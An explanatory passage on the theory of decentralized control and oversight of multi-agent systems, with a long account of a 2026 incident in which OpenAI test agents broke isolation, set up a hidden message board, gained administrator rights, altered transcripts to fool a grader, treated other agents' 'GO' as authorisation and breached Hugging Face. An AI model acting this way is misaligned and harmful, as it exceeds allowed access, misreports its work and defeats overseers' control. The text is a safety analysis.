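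This limit comes from splitting the observations. Rice's theorem does not explain it, because the system here has finitely many states. Tripakis (2001) showed this in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, using observers who only watch. After a run, each observer gives a full record of what it saw to a central judge, who has to determine whether the run obeyed the rule. An algorithm can determine whether the judge will always succeed if there is one observer, but no algorithm can do so for every system with two or more.

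Suppose an agent works in either an approved mode or a forbidden mode. One observer sees only which tasks it does, and the other sees only the letters it writes.

| Task | Written in approved mode | Written in forbidden mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | ba | a |

If the agent does task 1 and then task 2, it writes "aba" in either mode, so the judge cannot tell the mode. A single observer who saw both the tasks and the letters could tell, because the second task begins after one letter in approved mode and after two in forbidden mode. Whether the judge can ever be fooled depends on whether some series of tasks gives the same text in both modes. The logician Emil Post proved in 1946 that no method can determine this for every table of words, and Tripakis's proof relies on that result.

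Even when the judge can always succeed, the observers may need unlimited memory. In an example from Tripakis's *Decentralized Observation Problems* (2005), one observer sees only event a, the other sees only event b, and a run obeys the rule exactly when both events occur equally often. The observers have to count the events, and the counts can grow without limit. The paper also reports that whether the judge can always succeed becomes decidable if the observers can exchange messages during the run over a network that loses nothing, keeps messages in order and has a known maximum delay.

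In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) asked how to design the agents themselves. Given a set of processes, the connections between them and a specification, the task is to find a program for each process so that together they meet the specification whatever inputs arrive. Pnueli and Rosner showed that this problem is undecidable even for two processes that receive separate inputs and do not communicate. The programs must have finite memory, but nobody knows in advance how much they need, so failing to find a solution with a thousand states does not rule out one with a million.

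Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005) showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that the design problem is decidable if and only if the network has no information fork. A network has an information fork if two processes receive information from outside and neither can fully work out what the other received. A program can quickly check for one. A two-way ring has a fork with five processes but not with four. Two agents that take private messages from different customers also form a fork. Sending one of them a copy of everything the other receives removes the fork.

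A decidable problem may still be too hard to solve in practice. When information flows in only one direction along a line of processes, an algorithm exists, but *Synthesizing Distributed Systems* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) describes its running time as nonelementary, meaning that in the worst case it grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height, such as 2<sup>n</sup> or 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>.

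Some of the conditions that designers use to split a large problem into smaller ones are also undecidable. In *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved this for two such conditions, using systems with just five kinds of event. They found restrictions under which both conditions become decidable.

### The cost of planning for a team

A designer may want to find the plan that gives a cooperating team the highest expected reward, instead of forbidding sequences. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* how much harder finding this plan becomes when each agent has its own partial view. They considered finite systems with known probabilities and fewer steps than states.

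| Who acts | Complexity of finding the best plan | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with existing methods |
| Two or more agents with different partial views | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential, certainly not polynomial |

An agent's plan has to specify what it does after every series of observations it might make. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions at each of five steps, and receive one of two observations between steps. Each agent then has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 series of observations to plan for, counting the empty series at the first step. This gives 2<sup>31</sup> plans per agent and about 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> pairs of plans. With ten steps, the number of pairs has 616 digits.

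A single agent has a huge number of possible plans, but it can summarise everything it has seen as a probability for each possible current state. In a team, each agent also has to allow for what the others may have seen, because this affects what they will do.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues turns a puzzle about tiles into a planning problem. Each of two agents learns the position of one random square in a grid and names a tile to put there. The team incurs a penalty if the two squares are neighbours and the tiles do not fit together, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. Neither agent sees the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding penalties only if their plans contain the same valid tiling of the whole grid. The positions arrive one binary digit at a time, so a planning problem with a short description and 80 steps can represent a grid with more than a trillion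 squares.

This result shows that no method can find the best plan quickly for every team. It does not show that the problem is hard for a particular team, or that a merely good plan is hard to find. Few real teams resemble the tile puzzle, and agents that can share all their observations instantly and freely can plan as if they were one agent. The result also does not establish how well agents perform with a plan that they have learned or that someone has written by hand.

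Some rules for large groups are easy to enforce because of their structure. Ramadge and Wonham discuss the rule that at most k agents may use a resource at once. If the agents are otherwise independent, an algorithm can find the most permissive supervisor in time that grows polynomially with the number of agents. But if they share even one event, no polynomial-time method works in every case.

### Laws designed in advance

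Designers can avoid some of these problems by restricting the agents before they start. In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws for artificial agents, rules that every agent follows so that the agents don't have to negotiate or rely on a supervisor. For example, if every row in a warehouse is one-way, no two robots can meet head-on in a row, even if each sees only the neighbouring squares. A useful law must also let every agent reach its goals, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

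A social law could replace the supervisor in the accounts example by requiring agents to stop sending orders at 17:50 and the administrator to freeze the accounts at 18:00. This works if every order arrives within nine minutes and all clocks are correct to within 20 seconds. Nobody has to observe deliveries, but the agents stop ordering for ten minutes even when no orders are in transit. If an order takes an hour, the law fails, whereas a supervisor that waits for acknowledgements would still be correct.

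A law also depends on agents obeying it. In 1996, Ronen Brafman and Tennenholtz studied partially controlled systems, in which the designer can program only some of the agents. The programmed agents can influence the others by rewarding or punishing them, provided they can detect what the others do.

Tennenholtz, in *On Stable Multi-Agent Behavior in Face of Uncertainty*, looked for stable plans for two agents. In a stable plan, if one agent departs from its part and this prevents the designer's goal from being achieved, the other agent will notice. For instance, a designer could plan two robots' routes so that they pass each other at an agreed place and time. If one robot is not there, the other reports it.

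If the list of possible states is short enough to search, checking whether a plan is stable takes polynomial time, but finding a stable plan is NP-complete. Finding one becomes easier if the designer requires every violation to be detected within a fixed number of steps, because an algorithm can then assemble the plan from short overlapping pieces and check each piece separately. These plans give no protection when both agents depart from the plan together. They also rely on punishment, which deters only agents whose choices depend on the payoff they expect.

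### Agents without a fixed list of events

The more recent *Controller Synthesis Method for Multi-Agent System Based on Temporal Logic Specification* (Huang and Cao, 2025) covers agents with conflicting goals. It divides agents into cooperative ones, whose actions a controller chooses, and competitors, which choose actions at random with known probabilities. The designer writes a rule in temporal logic and sets a minimum probability for meeting it. For every possible controller, the algorithm then uses a model checker to calculate how likely the system is to obey the rule.

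The number of possible controllers limits this method. If two cooperative agents each have three actions, there are nine joint actions in every state. With ten states, this gives 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, controllers. The method also assumes that the agents, their actions and the competitors' probabilities are known and never change.

Language-model agents rarely meet these conditions, because they can write new code and gain new tools as they run. Without a fixed list of events, the designer can neither write down L, the set of event sequences that can occur, nor check the formula for uncontrollable events.

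A designer can restore a finite list by making every action pass through a gateway that accepts only a few kinds of request, such as "send", "write" and "run code", and refuses everything else. But harmless code and code that deletes a database may then both appear as "run code", so the gateway has to treat them the same way, just as the supervisor had to treat "send" and "send, deliver" the same way. The designer can add more kinds of request, but by Rice's theorem no finite list can separate all harmless programs from all harmful ones.

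Assuming the worst is another way to allow for unknown events, but it can make a supervisor useless. Suppose someone may connect an agent D that orders from the same supplier without the supervisor observing the orders. A delivery is then possible at any moment, even when A and B have nothing in transit, so even the most permissive correct supervisor never allows the accounts to be frozen. To make a freeze possible again, the operator has to change the system, for example by having the supplier reject orders from agents not registered with the supervisor.

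## The 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

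### From one note to a message board

The behaviour began in training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file that was missing from its environment, so it left a note in a shared store from which agents could install software, asking other agents to upload the file. It wrote in its reasoning that this would probably not work. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. The shared login that OpenAI had given the agents for installing software also let them write to the store, so they did not have to break into anything.

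By late May, agents were also getting around the block on internet access, and by late June some had gained administrator rights to the store. On 4 July, their traffic overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the notes, and resumed its tests on 7 July.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its safeguards against hacking switched off.

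By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. That evening, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task set up what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it posted a request for ideas.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later reconstructed what followed. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly ten a minute.

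### A coordinator and its rules

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred that a grader would read the records of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents spent the following days looking for ways to make cheating look like an honest solution, even though doing so would not have raised their scores.

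About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the new agent became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work traceable to this coordinator. It was never in sole charge, and other agents led the later attack on Hugging Face.

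The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, and an agent planning a risky step could announce it and wait to see whether another agent posted VETO. In one case, a shared file disappeared while agent B, which was responsible for it, was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to upload it because only B was supposed to upload the file. D announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the copy. B later returned and thanked D.

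Nothing enforced these rules, although they resemble supervision. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead. Another complained that its neighbours had ignored requests to pause and were blocking its work. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

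Some experiments could prevent an agent from completing its own task. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers, usually agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its work early for an experiment. The others urged it to do so, and it agreed, reasoning that the grader would probably reject its answer anyway.

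### The attack

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at the tasks, or details of how the grader worked. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated this and shared the method, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects.

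Wijk and colleagues studied 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. The share of them taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%, although some may have joined only briefly. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined very quickly. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

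This rise looks like the cascades described earlier and like the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments. But nobody has measured how likely the internal model is to join when it sees one, ten or a hundred others attacking, so nobody can calculate where the tipping point was.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers did not check these labels in detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, but also describes agents that kept attacking because of their mistaken belief about the grader.

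### Refusals and altered records

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely stopped because of this. A few left, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical". Another agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. 38148c had posted the exposed credentials and found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, but it vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a person. The agent that had proposed it obeyed.

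The agents never raised an alarm outside the group. In about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person. Some decided it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. At least one agent reported a security problem on the message board instead.

Agents also tried to change the records of their own work to mislead the grader they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These alterations were all small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

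OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Anyone reconstructing an incident from such records needs to know which of them the agents could change.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

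Agents rarely gave up on these tasks. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent, and agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the board. Training had also sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that agents tried to probe their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model.

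OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool. It believes some agents carried this habit over to situations where the tool was switched off. During the same training, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

Finally, agents adopted one another's goals. One agent paused because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

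These explanations are plausible, but they come mainly from OpenAI's search through its own records. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removed one cause at a time, such as repeating the test without the 198 unsolved tasks. The best experimental evidence comes from a test built after the incident. Models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary.

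### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their agreement with the company covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Almost all their data came from 7 July or later, and they could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

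They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit they received enough to cover just over 90% of the activity on the board.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read them all and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and once failed to point out that an agent had given a malicious change an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule this out.

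Critics called the investigation too small and too narrow. Some also argued that it should not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit the result and the investigators depend on its goodwill for future access. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this but stand by their conclusions. They write that METR needs good relations with companies, and that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions during drafting and editing. Their finding about altered transcripts is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. That they could include it suggests the terms restricted the questions they could ask more than what they could report.

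*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter summary quotes the models, but neither document shows how staff reached their decisions. This omission matters most for their decisions about the warnings that came before the attack.

### What people knew

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
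|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left the first note for other agents | |
| Late May | They reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gained an administrator's rights over the store | An alert led staff to the board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Their traffic caused an outage | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
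| 8–13 July | They set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | They gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

The alert on 27 June was the clearest missed opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced suspicious activity to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. When the store failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not know about the board or did not understand its importance. They treated the incident as a break-in to one piece of software, repaired that software and let the tests resume.

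On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. It did not yet suspect its agents. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had found traces of the agents' file store. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

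### Ending the agents' effects

It was also hard to stop the system completely, so that its agents, messages and jobs had no further effect. The rebuild on 6 July erased every message on the old board, but the internal model had been in training while that board existed and had probably learned to look for such channels. Its agents had a new board within three days after the rebuilt store came into use.

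At about 01:30 Universal Time on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment. The 11 most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, but do not know which one. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out. Some turned back to OpenAI's own systems.

On 19 July, agents using a different internal model in a separate test found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain an administrator's rights without repeating the work of the agents that had obtained the keys. Other agents that found the board after 13 July adopted the first group's system of signed messages.

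OpenAI had set up thousands of separate tests, each due to end when its agent finished or ran out of budget. The shared store joined them into something close to a single open-ended run, which Akhbari's formalism allows. Stopping every agent but keeping the store would therefore have preserved part of the system's state.

On 20 July, responders disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They later removed the store from this research environment. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work using the internal model and closely related models, but it found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

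### Could anyone have predicted it?

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Cotra, who had followed AI risk closely for years, was also surprised to find 1,200 agents working together, agents that gave up their own chances in order to help others, and a large effort to falsify records. OpenAI had already disclosed its models' involvement when the investigation began, but Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, left occasional notes and tried to steal answers.

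The incident's path depended heavily on small details, which is good evidence that nobody could have predicted it. Other agents had started a message board in the same store about five hours before PHASEONE10841 did, but far fewer agents used it. If the agents had known that the grader checked only the flag, many would probably have submitted their answers within a day and had no reason to attack anyone. No test of a single agent would have shown how the group would organise itself, because a lone agent has no others to recruit or obey.

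But OpenAI did not need to know the path to see that its agents could communicate. In Chandy and Lamport's model of a network, each agent had a channel to the store and another back from it, so a message could travel from any agent to any other. The property "no agent can pass information to another" fails in two steps, when one agent writes an entry and another reads it. A model checker would find this failure with two agents if the model let them write to the store. Giving each agent its own store would have closed this route, regardless of what the agents tried to send.

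The property "no agent can reach the internet" was harder to check, because it depended on faults in the store's software that even its maker did not know about. Agents had already reached the internet in May. Responders blocked the routes they knew about, but this did not rule out others. An agent reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming.

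Neither check would have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. Property prediction could show that the agents were able to communicate, but not that hundreds of them would use this to break into another company. Statistical prediction might have given a better warning. The training records already showed that serious unauthorised communication was becoming more common, but OpenAI did not measure this until after the incident. The OpenAI team had already seen in late May that agents were communicating and getting online, so Cotra's surprise was about the scale and purpose of the collaboration.

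The other explanation is that nobody was watching closely enough. Before July, OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The team could then have prevented the breach by stopping the tests. However, OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so its claim does not show what the monitors of early July would have caught. In a later three-week test, one employee each from METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

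More monitoring would not have been enough without a different response. OpenAI staff had seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June, when an alarm worked and they correctly identified its source, but they let the test continue. They might have responded the same way to an alert on 10 July, which is why OpenAI has since changed both its monitors and its rules for handling such alarms. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary published the same day that they "should have".

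## Human control shared among several people and organisations

The OpenAI employees who saw agents using a message board in late May did not lead the response to the outage in July, and Hugging Face did not know that the tests existed. Several groups could each observe or stop part of what the agents did, but nobody had both a full view of it and the authority to end it. Control is often divided this way when agents work across networks, which makes it unclear whether people are in control at all.

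### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Many policy-makers agreed that people must keep such control, but nobody had worked out in detail what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

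Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, and would still respond correctly if the reasons or facts changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent that stays out of a customer's database only because it lacks the password is not tracking the reason for staying out, and will go in if it finds the password.

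Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, nobody then has meaningful control over it.

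A person who only presses a button whenever a light goes on controls very little, even if they are present while the system runs. People can also help to control a system from a distance. For example, planners who give self-driving cars a separate lane help to keep them under control by preventing encounters with cyclists that the cars could not handle. Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is therefore to blame.

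OpenAI's tests in July met neither condition. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this reason did not stop them. The people who knew about the message board were not the ones with authority over the tests. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, repeats the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that the agents never checked with a person about their coordination. If they had asked the right person, someone with authority over the tests might have learned about the message board.

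### When nobody understands the combination

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that it may be unreasonable to expect one person to understand a large system, and that airline pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whom they never meet. In their view, pilots must check, or have someone check, that the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty, and designers must make that check possible. If a pilot has done this and the collision-avoidance system still fails, responsibility may trace back to the people who designed or maintained it.

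A chain of this kind works less well when every part functions correctly but the combination causes harm. Suppose that three companies own agent A, agent B and the store in the queue example. Each company understands its own program, and each program does what its owner intended, but x still ends at 15. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) raises the question of who is accountable for a harmful outcome that no single agent chose. It concerns buildings, where agents acting for different people may come to control heat, money and safety.

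The tracing condition suggests that someone must accept responsibility for the combination before it runs and be able to find out how its parts behave together. A safety lead did this for a team of programming agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments. Separate companies have no common manager to appoint such a person, so they would need a contract or a law to do so.

Another approach is to treat the group itself as an agent. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, point out that laws deal with individuals or organisations, and discuss whether the philosopher Christian List's idea of group agency could cover large groups of agents (swarms). List argues that we understand a company best as an agent with its own goals. This idea might help people describe a swarm, but it does not settle who is responsible. A court can fine a company because it has assets, and can question its directors.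 The agents on the message board had no assets or directors, so any penalty would have fallen on OpenAI, and someone there would still have had to understand what the group could do.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A person with the right knowledge and authority still has limited time. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can manage, and estimate it with a simple formula:

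fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the average time a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time as the average time a person then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, had described a similar relation using the time a robot stays active.

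If an agent can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11. The operator spends a minute on each of the other ten agents and returns to the first just in time. This leaves no time for anything unexpected, so 11 is an upper limit rather than a sensible workload.

The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be neglected long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If ten agents can work alone for ten minutes and an eleventh for only five, the team is too large, because the first ten need ten minutes of attention between them. Operators returning to an agent also need time to remember what it was doing. If this takes an extra minute, the interaction time doubles and the fan-out of identical agents falls from 11 to 6.

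*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports a study in which the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one operator could manage. Its new model distinguishes how long a robot can actually manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. An operator who checks each agent after four minutes, although it could work for ten, has time for only five agents. An operator who leaves the same agents for 20 minutes may seem able to manage 21, but each will perform below the acceptable level for half the time it is left alone.

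Agents that share files or messages are unlikely to be independent. Neglect time, which is how long an agent can be left unattended, is also based on performance, and an agent can perform its task very well while doing damage elsewhere. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 300 actions in ten minutes, and any of them might delete a database. To prevent irreversible harm, the operator should count only the time in which the agent cannot cause such harm. If that time is ten seconds and a check takes a minute, the fan-out, or number of agents one operator can manage, is 1.17. The operator can then manage only one agent and can hardly leave it unattended.

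If one person can supervise 11 agents at once (a fan-out of 11), supervising 700 agents would take 64 people. Each would see a small part of the group, and a message between agents with different supervisors might look harmless to both supervisors. Hiring more supervisors gives them enough time but brings back the problem of partial views, because the supervisors have to tell each other what they see.

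### When waiting helps

Robots that adjust to their neighbours may improve when left alone, because each new order interrupts an adjustment they haven't finished. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call this neglect benevolence in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Calculations of fan-out, by contrast, assume that neglect is harmful.

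In one experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to look for 40 targets. The operator broadcast a direction, which each robot misread by a random angle. Every two seconds, the robots corrected these errors by averaging their directions with their neighbours'. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the operator had to keep the swarm together.

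Each person worked under three conditions: without delay, with a ten-second delay for both orders and the picture of the swarm, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions. In the table, a higher connectivity score means the robots were more closely linked to their neighbours.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
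| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

People gave fewer commands when there was a delay, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. But people without a delay found the most targets, though their lead over people with a delay and predictions was not statistically significant. People with a delay and no predictions found the fewest. The experiment shows that interrupting a swarm makes it less well connected, but not that waiting gives the best result overall. A clearer test would have shown operators the swarm without delay and made them wait between commands.

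Waiting before giving a new order can be better than giving it immediately. Suppose a swarm is heading for a point ten metres away, and its speed in metres per minute always equals its remaining distance in metres. The operator now wants it to stop at five metres. If the operator changes the destination immediately, the swarm slows down as it approaches and takes 4.6 minutes to get within five centimetres. If the operator waits 42 seconds, the old order carries the swarm to five metres, and the new order keeps it there.

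*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems. It also gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene, because people have limited ability to judge it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that they do better with displays that show the robots' progress towards agreement.

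This research concerns swarms that are settling into a useful pattern. If agents are instead breaking into servers, waiting lets them continue. People may also step in too late if other agents are supposed to make repairs. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal to have agents respond to faults first and call a person only if they cannot fix them. Hochstein expects that agents will one day make a complex fault worse before anyone intervenes. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the failed repairs, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. This is a forecast, but it suggests that responders need a way to suspend the agents' repairs before starting their own.

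### Agreeing to stop at the same moment

People who share control may also have to agree on when to stop their agents. Suppose company P's agents buy a currency for a client while company Q's agents sell the same amount for that client, so the client's risks cancel out. If only one company stops its agents, the client is left with a large one-sided bet. The companies therefore want to stop together or not at all.

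P sends Q a message proposing to stop at noon. The message may get lost, so P won't stop without a reply. Q replies but cannot be sure that the reply arrived, so Q waits for confirmation. P confirms, but then needs to know that Q received the confirmation. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after two generals who can win only by attacking together and whose messengers may be captured.

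If messages can be lost, companies P and Q cannot guarantee that they will stop together, however many messages they exchange. Suppose a procedure guarantees that they either both stop or both continue, and that they continue if no message arrives. If they ever stop under this procedure, consider a run in which they stop after the fewest messages arrive. Now suppose that the last of these messages, and anything sent after it, had been lost. Its sender would notice no difference and would still stop. By the guarantee, the other company would stop too, so both would have stopped after fewer messages, which contradicts the choice of run. The companies can therefore never stop under such a procedure.

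Halpern and Moses explained this result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They showed that guaranteed simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and that messages which may get lost cannot create it, even if they all happen to arrive. Q learns of P's proposal when it arrives, and P learns that Q knows when Q's reply arrives. Each further message adds one more level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many.

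The theorem rules out certainty, but not a very high probability. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing ten copies is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. But one broken connection can block all ten. Companies also rarely need to stop at exactly the same moment. If messages always arrive within a minute and clocks agree to within a second, P can send an order at 11:58 to stop at noon, and the companies will stop within a second of each other. The danger is greatest during an outage or an attack, when nobody can rely on the messages and agents that stop only after everyone has agreed may keep running.

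### Permissions that expire

A safer design lets agents continue only if people keep renewing their permission. Each agent receives a permission that expires after a short time unless someone renews it, and the resource it uses rejects any request without a valid permission. The operator can stop the agents by no longer renewing their permissions. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced such permissions, called leases, in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files.

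Suppose the store gives agent A a 60-second permission at 12:00:00, and the operator loses contact with both A and the store at 12:00:10. The operator can no longer tell A to stop, and A may not detect that anything is wrong, but the store refuses A's requests from 12:01:00. If 700 agents have such permissions and each acts every two seconds, they can take at most about 21,000 more actions. If a separate service issues the permissions, any difference between its clock and the store's can make a permission last longer than 60 seconds. If the clocks agree to within a second, it lasts at most 61 seconds.

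Several organisations can share control in this way. If the store requires renewals from each of three organisations, any one can stop the agents by not renewing, even if it cannot reach the other two. But a failure at any of the three also stops the agents. If each organisation's renewal service is down for 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the agents are idle for about 26 hours a year. Requiring only two of the three renewals reduces this to less than two minutes a year, but then no organisation can stop the agents alone.

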